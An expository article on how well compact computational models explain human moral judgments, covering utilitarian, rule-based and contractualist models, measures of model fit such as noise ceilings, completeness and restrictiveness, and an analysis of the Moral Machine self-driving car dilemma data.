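# How Much of Human Moral Judgment Simple Computational Models Can Explain

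## What the models are and what data they are asked to explain

Computational models of moral judgment are formulas that predict which acts people will call right or wrong. A researcher describes a case as a short list of facts, gives each fact a number, combines the numbers into a predicted answer, and compares the prediction with people's actual answers. The facts, such as how many people an act harms or whether someone broke the law, are called the model's features. A compact model has few adjustable numbers, in practice from one to a few dozen. According to *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, researchers had long used computational models to study perception and value-based choice before anyone applied them to morality.

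### One case, and several kinds of answer

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes a typical case, in which an empty self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve. If it stays on course, it kills a girl, an old woman and a dog who are crossing the road illegally. If it swerves, it kills an infant, a woman and a dog who are crossing legally. The case comes from the Moral Machine, a website where Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine experiment*, gathered some 40 million decisions about what the car should do in such cases.

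The smallest unit of data in the field is one person's answer to one question. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) records the answer as 1 if the person would have a car swerve and 0 if they would have it stay. Other experimenters describe a single act and ask whether it is acceptable, yes or no. In one study from *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), the act is a holidaymaker's use of a powerful new fishing hook on a shared lake. Others ask for a rating. In a task described in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018), participants see that somebody earned money by giving another person electric shocks, and rate how much blame or praise the choice deserves.

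Researchers also pool people's answers to each dilemma, so the model has to predict the percentage who choose each option, and therefore how much people disagree. Suppose that 90 of 100 people would save the left-hand group in one dilemma, and 60 of 100 would in another. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) point out in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* that a good model should reproduce the difference between 90 and 60, as well as the majority's preference for the left-hand group in both dilemmas.

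These kinds of data measure different things. In *Modern Moral Psychology*, Malle and Robbins distinguish judgments of wrongness from judgments of blame, which build on the simpler wrongness judgments and take in more information. They also distinguish both from a person's own moral behaviour, and warn that conclusions about judgment may not apply to behaviour, or the reverse. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that people in the Moral Machine data appear to want some lives treated as worth more than others because the questions force a trolley-style choice. A model that fits such data well may therefore be partly capturing the effects of the question format.

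### Four families of model

Outcome-based models make an act's acceptability depend on the good and harm it produces. They borrow from consequentialism, the group of moral theories on which only results count, and above all from the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which sums everyone's welfare. For the car, Agrawal and colleagues give each of the twenty types of character (girl, dog, female doctor and so on) a weight, and add up the weights on each side:

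$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i l_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the weight of character type $i$ and $l_i$ is the number of characters of that type on the side. In the opening case the dogs cancel out, so the prediction depends on whether an infant and a woman outweigh a girl and an old woman. Agrawal and colleagues call this model "Utilitarian", which is a loose use of the word. Bentham counted everybody equally, which would make this case a tie, whereas these weights are fitted to people's answers and may well be higher for the girl than for the old woman.

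Rule-based models make acceptability depend on whether the act breaks a rule or principle, whatever the outcome. They draw on deontology, the tradition of Immanuel Kant, which bases morality on duties and constraints on action. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, proposes that two legal rules explain many of people's intuitions about runaway-trolley cases. The first forbids intentional battery. The second, the principle of double effect, can permit a harm foreseen as a side effect of pursuing a good aim but would forbid the same harm as a means to it. For the car, Agrawal and colleagues use two simpler principles: a penalty on any side that the car can save only by swerving, and a penalty on pedestrians who cross illegally and so, arguably, have waived some of their protection. Both penalties fall on the girl's group, so the model predicts that people will tend to say "stay". It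 would predict the same if only the characters on the two sides changed places. Researchers often add the two sums together, which gives a hybrid model with twenty-two adjustable numbers, one for each type of character and one for each principle.

Contractualist models make acceptability depend on what the affected people would agree to. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, traces the idea from Thomas Hobbes to modern philosophers such as John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they would occupy. An example from Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, shows how agreement can differ from the greatest total benefit. Two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving everything to the second person produces the largest total, $20,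 but the first person would never agree to that. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in bargaining theory, is the division that maximises the *product* of the two gains. Each person gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second, for a total of $15.

Psychologists have based models of moral judgment on agreement in two main ways. Virtual bargaining means judging an act by imagining the deal the affected people would strike if they could negotiate. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employee who must file a report by five o'clock on Friday but has spent the day helping the boss through a crisis. The boss would surely agree to a late report, so lateness seems fine. Universalization means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Suppose a fishery can sustain seven people using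 a new hook. If only three people want to use it, they can all do so. If ten want to, it is wrong for even one of them to start, although one extra hook does no damage on its own. An outcome-based model that counts only the effects of that one hook cannot produce this verdict.

Both methods fit the car case less naturally, because no one at the crossing has time to bargain. But pedestrians could agree on a policy in advance. Not knowing which side of the road they would be on, they might well prefer cars that stay in their lane, because such cars are predictable. The model's inputs would be each party's stakes under each policy, and the picture of the crossing doesn't show all of this information.

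Resource-rational models describe how people choose among these methods, on the premise that people trade accuracy against mental effort. *Resource-rational moral judgment* proposes that people may follow a general rule when little is at stake and turn to more effortful reasoning, about consequences or agreements, when a lot is. In the car example, a respondent might apply "don't swerve" without further thought when the two groups are alike, but start counting when one group has a dozen people in it. The approach draws on Derek Parfit, who argued that the best versions of the three older traditions converge. Levine, Chater and colleagues adapt his idea to psychology by treating rules and calculations about consequences as shortcuts to the agreement that people would reach with unlimited time. Their version is contractualist, but *What is morality for?* argues that the same trade-off between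 accuracy and effort can be combined with other moral theories, including forms of consequentialism.

### From values to predicted answers

A value is not yet an answer. If saving one side is worth 2.3 and saving the other 1.8, a strict maximiser would pick the first side every time, and real people don't. Most of these models therefore end with the softmax rule, which turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing each option:

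$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{stay}}}}{e^{v_{\text{stay}}} + e^{v_{\text{swerve}}}}$$

Suppose the weights, invented here for illustration, are 1.3 for the infant, 1.2 for the girl, 0.9 for the woman, 0.5 for the old woman and 0.1 for the dog. Staying saves the infant's group, worth 2.3, and swerving saves the girl's group, worth 1.8. The difference is 0.5, which the formula converts to a 62% chance that a respondent says "stay". The two principles then subtract 0.4 from the girl's group because saving it requires a swerve, and 0.8 because it is crossing illegally. Its value falls to 0.6, the difference grows to 1.7, and the predicted chance of "stay" rises to 85%. Only the difference matters, so adding another dog to each side would not change the prediction, and two sides of equal value give 50%.

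With two options, the softmax rule is equivalent to logistic regression, a routine statistical method. Some versions add a number for the steepness of the curve, which Yu and colleagues call β. When β is large, even a small difference in value makes the choice nearly certain. With β at 4, the original difference of 0.5 would give a probability of 88% instead of 62%. Others, such as the universalization model, include a bias, a general lean towards "acceptable" or "unacceptable" when the values are about equal.

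Researchers find the weights by searching for the values that make the recorded answers most probable, which is called "fitting" the parameters. Suppose three people see the car case, and two say "stay" and one says "swerve". Weights that imply a 62% chance of "stay" give that set of answers a probability of 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.146. Weights that imply an 85% chance give it a probability of only about 0.108, so they fit worse. The best possible fit is at about 67%, the proportion who said "stay".

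Fitting one dilemma is easy, because infinitely many combinations of weights produce 67%. The model is constrained because the girl's weight must be the same in every dilemma where a girl appears, whether she is beside a doctor or a cat, on the left or the right. If people value her differently depending on who is with her, no choice of weights will fit every case, and the remaining errors are the model's residual.

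A model can also fit people's answers well without showing how they reach them. Yu and colleagues make this point about a parameter that measures how much money a person demands for causing another person pain. A high value could mean that the person finds the other's pain especially bad or that they find money earned by hurting someone less appealing, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

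### Describing judgments and endorsing them

Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, distinguishes normative morality, which is what actually is good or bad, from descriptive morality, which is what people consider good or bad. The models are descriptive, even when they are named after philosophical theories. If the fitted weights favor a girl over an old woman, that is a finding about the respondents and doesn't justify the preference. Likewise, a utilitarian model's poor predictions don't make utilitarianism false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* includes a familiar defense of moral theories, that people's failure to judge rightly may only show that they are morally deficient.

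The two senses are connected, though. In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, philosophers adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two cohere. Peter Singer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology*, took this to mean treating moral judgments as data for testing theories. Le Pargneux defends borrowing from philosophy on the grounds that philosophers often design theories to match ordinary intuitions, at least in simple cases, which makes those theories sensible first guesses about how ordinary people judge. We should therefore expect the theories to match people's judgments fairly well in simple cases.

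### Features and the rule that combines them

Each formula above is a combination rule, which turns a prepared list of a scene's features into a judgment. The list might include one girl, one old woman and one dog, and the fact that they are crossing illegally, but omit the colour of the car as irrelevant. Recognising the features is a separate task, which the experimenter does in most of these experiments.

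Kim and colleagues write the model in two steps. The first uses a fixed table of zeros and ones to convert the characters into more abstract features such as "old", "female" or "doctor". The second applies the fitted weights to those features. They leave the question of how a mind might acquire the table to later work.

Even after the list of features is settled, a simple sum assumes that each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the others. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that a naive description of the Moral Machine dilemmas allows more than 11,000 three-way interactions, any of which might matter to people. A model with twenty-two numbers assumes that nearly all of these interactions can be left out.

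Outside the laboratory, recognition may be the larger part of moral judgment. Levine and colleagues, discussing office life, observe that "Maximise profits" is a short rule that always applies but gives an employee little help in deciding which printer paper to buy. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) argues similarly that moral rules in general take little computation to apply at the moment of decision, but only because someone has already gathered the vast knowledge that makes them hold in practice. A model with compact arithmetic can therefore still depend on a great deal of knowledge that nobody has written down.

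### Why AI researchers care

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the current ways to train AI systems to act on human values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many human judgments of a system's answers and train the system to give answers that people prefer. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, have the system criticise and revise its own answers using that list, and then train it on the revised answers. Constitutional AI needs less human-labelled data.

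If a couple of dozen numbers can reproduce people's moral judgments, developers might be able to state human values briefly, inspect them and argue about them. If large parts of human judgment don't fit any short formula, a system will have to learn them from a great many examples, and no one will be able to read off what it has learned. The result could also be mixed, with a short rule for combining features but no short rule for recognising them. For example, a system can use a written principle against cruelty only if it can already tell which acts are cruel.

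The questions are how much of the variation in people's moral judgments simple models explain, how much that share depends on the kind of data and on how fully the experimenter has described the cases beforehand, and what makes up the unexplained variation.

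## How to measure the share of moral judgment a model explains

The share of moral judgment a model explains depends on which score researchers choose and whether they compare the model's predictions with single answers or with averages. An invented example shows the differences.

Suppose a researcher asks people whether each of many acts is acceptable. The acts come in four equally common kinds. Acts that hurt someone and involve a lie are acceptable to 20% of the public, acts that hurt someone without a lie to 40%, lies that hurt nobody to 60%, and acts that involve neither harm nor a lie to 80%. If a model's only feature is whether the act hurts someone, its best predictions are 30% for the harmful acts and 70% for the rest.

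### Four scores for one model

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation between the model's predictions (30, 30, 70, 70) and the true percentages (20, 40, 60, 80) is 0.89.

Squaring the correlation gives r squared, the explained variance, which here is 0.80. Comparing errors gives the same figure. Someone who guessed 50% for every act would have a mean squared error of 0.05, with percentages written as fractions. The model misses each percentage by ten points, so its mean squared error is 0.01, which is four fifths lower. The two calculations agree only because the model's predictions are at the right level. A model that predicted 3% and 7% would have the same correlation of 0.89, although its predictions would be far too low.

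Accuracy is the proportion of individual answers that a model predicts correctly. If the one-feature model predicts "unacceptable" for every harmful act and "acceptable" for the others, it is right 70% of the time. Adding the second feature, lying, would not raise accuracy, because the majority's answer is the same with or without a lie. Distinguishing a 60% majority from an 80% majority does not improve a model's accuracy. Accuracy also depends on how lopsided the answers are. If 90% of people condemned each act, a model that always predicted condemnation would be 90% accurate.

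AUC, short for "area under the curve", uses the predicted percentages themselves. For a randomly chosen pair of one "acceptable" and one "unacceptable" answer, AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher prediction to the act that got the "acceptable" answer, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The one-feature model has an AUC of 0.70, and a model with both features would reach 0.75.

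One model, on one set of judgments, has a correlation of 0.89, an r squared of 0.80, an accuracy of 70% and an AUC of 0.70. There is no general way to convert one of these into another, and the same score can mean different things in different fields. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, point out that 55% accuracy would be strikingly good for predicting whether a stock will rise or fall but dismal for predicting the movement of a planet.

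### Why averaging raises r squared

The r squared of 0.80 measures how well the model predicts percentages. Suppose the researcher instead wants to predict individual answers, recorded as 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable". Always guessing 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The one-feature model lowers this to 0.21, a reduction of only 16%. Even someone who knew all four true percentages could get no lower than 0.20, because people disagree about every kind of act.

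If the researcher averages several people's answers to each act, their individual differences partly cancel out, and r squared rises:

| People averaged per act | r squared of the one-feature model | r squared of the best possible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Every row uses the same model. A paper could truthfully report that it explains 16% or 80% of the variance in moral judgments, depending on whether the model is predicting what a particular person will say or which acts the public as a whole will find worse.

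### The noise ceiling

The right-hand column of the table is the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that people disagree or answer inconsistently. In real data nobody knows the true percentages, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well people agree with one another. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies a common method to ratings of images. The researchers split 25 raters at random into two groups, averaged each group's ratings of each image, and correlated the groups' averages. They repeated this twenty times and corrected for each group being only half the size of the full sample. The result is the reliability of the average rating, and its square root is the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach.

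Reliability grows with the number of raters in a predictable way. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives an example using ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, but averaging about 7.4 ratings per photograph raised the ceiling, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach, to about 0.74. The model's correlation with the averages was 0.26, or roughly 35% of the ceiling. By the same formula, the ceiling would be 0.37 with one rating per photograph and 0.97 with a hundred.

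The term "noise ceiling" can also refer to different standards. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses both how well a typical rater's answers correlate with the average of everyone else's and how well an ideal model of the average would do. The second standard is higher because a single rater has personal quirks that an ideal model lacks. A model can therefore reach "human level" on the first standard and still fall well short of the second.

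In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found that four common estimators used with brain recordings understate the true noise ceiling in various settings. When the estimated ceiling is too low, a model appears closer to perfect than it is.

The usual ceiling counts stable disagreement between people as unavoidable error, but a model with information about who is answering could remove that error. For example, if half the public always condemns white lies and the other half never does, a model that makes one prediction for everybody will be wrong half the time. Researchers can separate stable disagreement from inconsistency only by asking the same people the same questions more than once.

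### In-sample and held-out tests

A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in a particular sample. In the extreme case, a model with a separate number for every act will reproduce the average answer for each act exactly, but its perfect score is no evidence that it would predict the next sample. In-sample scores, which researchers compute on the same answers they used to fit the model, tend to be too high.

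Researchers usually test a model on answers that were not used to fit it. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the answers at random into ten parts, fit the model to nine and score it on the tenth. They do this ten times, using a different part as the test each time, and average the scores.

The score also depends on which data researchers hold back. If they hold back random answers, the same dilemmas will usually appear in both the fitting data and the test data, so the score measures only how well the model predicts further answers to familiar dilemmas. A table of the average past answer to each dilemma would do very well on this test, even though it couldn't predict answers to a new dilemma. To test whether a model extends to new dilemmas, researchers have to hold back every answer to some dilemmas.

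### Completeness

Economists face the same problem in judging models of how people choose. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose dividing a model's improvement over a naive guess by the largest improvement possible with the same features:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

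Each $E$ is a prediction error on held-out data. For single answers in the invented example, the three errors are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.20, so the one-feature model is (0.25 − 0.21)/(0.25 − 0.20) = 80% complete. If the error is squared error and the naive guess is the overall average, completeness equals the model's r squared divided by the best possible r squared. This ratio is 80% in every row of the table above, so the measure removes the effect of averaging.

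To estimate the best possible error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table, which predicts the average past answer to each case. When there are too few answers per case for this to work, researchers can train a flexible machine-learning system and use its error instead, as Agrawal and colleagues did with the Moral Machine data. Such a system may predict less accurately than is possible, so the resulting figure is an upper bound on completeness.

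A model can leave most of the error in place and still be nearly complete. In one data set, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive guess, the lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, reduced this to 68.43. That is only a third less error, but the lookup table could get no lower than 65.58 because the students disagreed with one another, so prospect theory is 92% complete.

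The second example concerns perceived randomness. People typed strings of eight "coin flips", trying to imitate a fair coin, and the models had to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Always guessing 50% gives an error of 0.25. The better of two existing models, which assumes that people switch too often between heads and tails, reached 0.2492, and the lookup table reached 0.2441. People are hard to predict here whatever the method, but the model captures just 14% of what is predictable. (An earlier draft, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, put prospect theory at 95%. Its introduction put the randomness model at 24%, but its own results table has 14%.)

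A low completeness score doesn't show where a model goes wrong, but further tests can. In their coin-flip study, Kleinberg and colleagues gave standard machine-learning algorithms features drawn from earlier research. The algorithms came close to the lookup table, and they kept much of their advantage over the existing models even with only a few of the features. Earlier researchers had apparently found roughly the right features but combined them badly.

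Completeness is always relative to the features supplied. In the invented example, the one-feature model is 100% complete if harm is the only feature on the list, because no other formula could do better with harm alone. It drops to 80% when the researcher adds lying to the list, although its predictions have not changed. Similarly, Fudenberg and colleagues find that the number of heads in the first seven coin flips is enough for 59% of the improvement that the full sequence allows. Information about the people answering is a feature too. When the economists sorted the Zurich students into three groups by their answers to a few of the lotteries, the lowest achievable error fell from about 66 to about 55.

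If a moral model is 100% complete, there is no better rule for combining the features on the experimenter's list. The list may still omit things that matter to people, and the score doesn't show how people recognise the features.

A model's completeness also depends on the cases used to test it. Fudenberg and colleagues tested one model of how people play unfamiliar games. It was 68% complete on games where no option was plainly inferior, and 97% complete on games where one option stood out as the best reply to an unpredictable opponent. Likewise, a crude model of moral judgment may look nearly complete if it is tested mostly on easy cases.

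### Restrictiveness

A model can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this flexibility in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* by generating random data sets that people could conceivably have produced and fitting the model to each. Their measure, restrictiveness, is the model's average error on this artificial data divided by the naive guess's average error. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits the artificial data no better than the naive guess.

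In the invented example, suppose that any four percentages are equally conceivable and that the naive guess is always 50%. The one-feature model, which has two adjustable numbers, then has a restrictiveness of 0.50. Adding a third number, for lying, raises its completeness from 80% to 100% but halves its restrictiveness to 0.25. A perfect fit is not very impressive when a model has three adjustable numbers and only four percentages to fit. A good fit would be much more impressive for a twenty-two-number model of the Moral Machine data if it has to fit thousands of different dilemmas, because the model could not come close to most of the patterns people's answers might have formed.

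Prospect theory does less well on this measure. On the lotteries that involved only gains, a three-parameter version was 95% complete, but its restrictiveness was just 0.28. The only conditions on the artificial data were that a lottery's value must lie between its two prizes and that a plainly better lottery must be worth more. Disappointment aversion, a rival model in which people especially dislike results that fall short of a lottery's value to them, scored 0.47 for restrictiveness but only 27% for completeness. It rules out more patterns of choice than prospect theory does, including many that people actually show.

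Researchers can also use the two measures to judge whether an extra parameter is worth having. In an earlier draft, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) dropped the parameter that controls how quickly extra money loses its value. Completeness fell only from 95% to 91%, while restrictiveness rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, uses a harder test, which takes a model's parameters from earlier studies and fits nothing to the new data. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness on the Zurich lotteries. Expected utility theory, in which people weigh each prize's value to them by its true probability, kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. The earlier studies had also narrowed prospect theory's parameters so much that it was no longer more permissive than disappointment aversion. Researchers who refit a moral model's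 weights in every experiment do not put it through this test.

### Description length

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang leave it to the researcher to decide how much completeness is worth how much restrictiveness. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in one number by treating a model as a way of compressing data. If a model makes the recorded answers probable, a short message is enough to state them. The description length is the length of that message plus a charge for flexibility:

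$$L = -\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best parameters}) + \text{COMP}$$

The complexity term, COMP, is the logarithm of a sum over every data set that the experiment could have produced. Each data set contributes the highest probability that the model can give it by adjusting its parameters.

In a simple example, two people each answer "yes" or "no". A rigid model fixes the probability of "yes" at 50%, so each of the four possible results has a probability of 0.25. These add up to 1, so the complexity penalty, which is the base-2 logarithm of the total, is zero, and stating any result takes 2 bits. A flexible model allows any probability of "yes", so it can be fitted to each result separately. The best fit gives "yes, yes" and "no, no" a probability of 1 each, and the two mixed results 0.25 each. The total is 2.5, so the penalty is 1.3 bits. If both people say "yes", the flexible model takes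 1.3 bits, compared with 2 for the rigid model. If they disagree, it takes 3.3 bits, because it fits the result no better than the rigid model and the penalty still applies.

More common methods, AIC and BIC, penalize a model for each adjustable number. Cueva shows how badly this can mislead by comparing expected utility theory with dual theory, in which people distort probabilities but value money in direct proportion to its amount. Cueva's version of each theory has two adjustable numbers. In expected utility, both affect how sharply the value of extra money declines, so they partly duplicate each other. In dual theory, one bends the curve of distorted probabilities and the other raises or lowers it, which allows a much wider range of patterns. The complexity penalties are 1.88 nats for expected utility and 5.12 for dual theory (a nat is about 1.44 bits). To overcome the difference, dual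 theory must make the data about 26 times as probable as expected utility does.

Cueva then simulated 10,000 noisy data sets from each theory and checked how often each method identified the right one. When expected utility had generated the data, AIC and BIC selected it only 48% of the time, no better than chance, because dual theory was flexible enough to fit the noise. Cross-validation selected correctly 68% of the time, and description length 99%. When dual theory had generated the data, every method was right about 99% of the time or more. Testing on held-out data, as cross-validation does, can therefore still favor a flexible model that is wrong.

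Description length has two limitations. First, the complexity penalty depends on the experiment as well as the model. If all the prizes are similar, for instance, a parameter for the value of money has little effect on the predictions, so the penalty is smaller. Second, the method ranks only the models that researchers have thought of, and the best of these may still leave most of the predictable variation unexplained. Cueva therefore defines a compression version of completeness, the fraction of the available compression that a model achieves. Cueva also applies the general method to social preferences as well as lotteries.

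### Questions to ask about a reported fit

Suppose a paper reports that a model explains 90% of the variance in people's moral judgments. Four questions help to show what the figure is worth:

- Did the researchers predict single answers or averages, and how many people did they average?
- Did they score the model on answers they had held back, and were those answers to new dilemmas or to the same ones?
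- Which ceiling did they compare it with: a typical person, an ideal model of the average, or none?
- Who chose the features, and could a model with the same number of parameters have fitted almost any answers to those cases?

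## Millions of online choices: the Moral Machine data

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016, first in English and later in nine more languages. Each visitor saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and two possible outcomes, and answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. In 2020, Agrawal and colleagues called the Moral Machine the largest experiment on moral reasoning ever conducted. They used its data to test how well a small model can predict people's answers to new dilemmas.

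### How the website generated its dilemmas

A program put one to five characters in each group, drawing on twenty types that included babies in strollers, pregnant women, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Visitors answered thirteen dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and there were two on each of six themes: women against men, young against old, fit against large, high against low social status, humans against pets, and more characters against fewer. The program also chose at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 26 million themed dilemmas were possible, so hardly anyone would have seen the same one twice.

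Because the program varied many attributes at random, researchers can estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more characters over fewer. Predicting what people will choose when these effects conflict, for example when the younger group is smaller and is crossing illegally, also requires a rule for combining them.

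The visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any country. Preferences also vary between groups of countries and between individuals, but the models Agrawal and colleagues fitted make the same prediction for everyone.

### Twenty-two numbers against three thousand

Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must kill one of two groups of pedestrians. They compared three ways of giving each side a value:

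$$\begin{aligned}
\text{utilitarian:}\quad U &= \sum_i u_i l_i \\
\text{deontological:}\quad D &= \lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2 \\
\text{hybrid:}\quad H &= U + D
\end{aligned}$$

Here $U$ is the weighted sum of the characters on a side. In $D$, $f_1$ is 1 if the car can save the side only by swerving, $f_2$ is 1 if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally, and each is otherwise 0. The fitted weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the two penalties. All three models use the softmax rule.

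For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network, a flexible formula with more than three thousand adjustable numbers. Its forty-two inputs were the counts of the twenty character types on each side, the side the car was heading towards and the state of the crossing signal. The network uses the same information as the hybrid model, but it can weight a character differently from one dilemma to the next.

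The researchers fitted every model to about 80% of the dilemmas and scored it on the rest. They split the data by dilemma instead of by answer, so the scores measure how well each model predicts answers to new dilemmas. The exception is the lookup table in the last row, which predicts answers to each dilemma from the answers people gave to that same dilemma.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Accuracy | AUC | AIC (lower is better) |
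|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 0.630 | 0.631 | 1.303 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 0.719 | 0.779 | 1.161 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 0.756 | 0.814 | 1.052 |
| Hybrid plus the six themes | 28 | 0.760 | 0.823 | 1.021 |
| Final model | about 200 | 0.768 | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 0.768 | 0.833 | 0.999 |
| Lookup table | one per dilemma | 0.804 | 0.890 | – |

The deontological model predicts 63% of answers without using any information about who would die. The utilitarian model, which does not use the signal or the car's direction, predicts 72%. Much of its accuracy comes from giving characters different weights. In an earlier analysis of 12.5 million decisions, Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with the same weight for every character, including animals, was only 57% accurate. Using one weight for humans and another for animals raised accuracy to 63%, and using a separate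 weight for each of the twenty character types raised it to 73%.

Guessing would be right half the time, so the hybrid model's completeness on accuracy, measured against the network, is

$$\frac{0.756 - 0.5}{0.768 - 0.5} \approx 96\%$$

Against the lookup table it is 0.256/0.304, or about 84%. The corresponding figures for AUC are 94% and 81%.

The AIC is a stricter measure than accuracy, which ignores the size of a majority. With millions of answers, its penalty for extra parameters is negligible, so it is almost exactly twice the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the answer a person chose. A model that always guessed 50% would score 1.386. By this measure, the hybrid model achieves 86% of the network's improvement over guessing. The utilitarian model achieves only 58%, compared with 82% when measured by accuracy. The small models are better at predicting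 which side most people will save than at predicting how large the majority will be.

Small models also need less data. In the 2019 analysis, the network predicted choices better than they did only when it was trained on more than about 100,000 decisions. In a laboratory experiment of ordinary size, the formula with twenty-two numbers would have predicted choices better than the network.

### Why the lookup table scores too high

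Agrawal and colleagues call the lookup table's score the "empirical upper bound", but note that they did not calculate it on held-out data. The table predicts each person's answer from a set of answers that includes that person's own. If only one person has seen a dilemma, the table's prediction for that dilemma is always correct.

The advantage persists when a few more people answer each dilemma. Suppose three people answer a dilemma on which the public is evenly split. They all agree by chance one time in four, and the table scores 100%. Otherwise they split two to one, and it scores 67%. Its average score is 75%, although no method could correctly predict a fourth person's answer more than half the time.

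Many dilemmas in the Moral Machine data received very few answers. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) found 1.7 million unique scenarios in a different subset of the data, which held 5.4 million decisions from people who had filled in the website's survey. The best achievable accuracy on Agrawal and colleagues' data must therefore be below 0.804. It is at least about 0.768, because the network reached that on new dilemmas. This puts the hybrid model's completeness on accuracy between 84% and 96%.

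Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the truth is nearer the upper figure. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 104,000 adjustable numbers. It correctly predicted 77.1% of choices in scenarios held back from training, and their largest version reached 77.5%. The two studies used different subsets of the data, so a gap of a few tenths of a point means little. But a network about thirty times the size of Agrawal and colleagues' got almost the same score, which is what we'd expect if most of the remaining errors came from people disagreeing about the same scenario.

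### Scientific Regret Minimization

Even a good model makes systematic errors, and the usual way to find them is to look at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this works badly with very large data sets. Let $y$ be the recorded percentage for a dilemma, $f$ the true percentage and $g$ the model's prediction. If the noise in the data has variance $\sigma^2$, then

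$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

The first term on the right is the model's real error, which a better model could reduce, and the second is noise. Among millions of dilemmas, a few will have extreme noise, and these will top any list of the largest errors.

The largest error shows the problem. A car is heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to keep the car in its lane, killing the four humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5%, and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found forty-four very similar dilemmas, which had the same kinds of people in the car's path, only pets on the other side, equal numbers on both sides and no signal. In each, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans.

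They conclude that the data for this dilemma are noisy and that nobody should change the model to fit them. But sampling error is far too small to be the cause. If the true figure were 17%, a sample of 649 people would usually come within three percentage points of it. A recording fault or a burst of automated clicks seems more likely. The paper's supplement contains other suspicious entries, including a dilemma in which none of 1,124 people killed the left-hand group, although the network predicted that 44% would.

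Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare the compact model with the network instead of with the raw data. The network's prediction for a dilemma draws on what it learned from similar dilemmas, so a single corrupted record has little effect. Where the two disagree, the compact model probably fails to capture something predictable. The researchers look for a pattern in the largest disagreements, add a feature to capture it, refit the model and repeat. They call the method Scientific Regret Minimization, after a machine learning term for avoidable loss. It works only if the data set is large enough for the network's errors to be smaller than the noise, and it can't reveal patterns that the network doesn't capture either.

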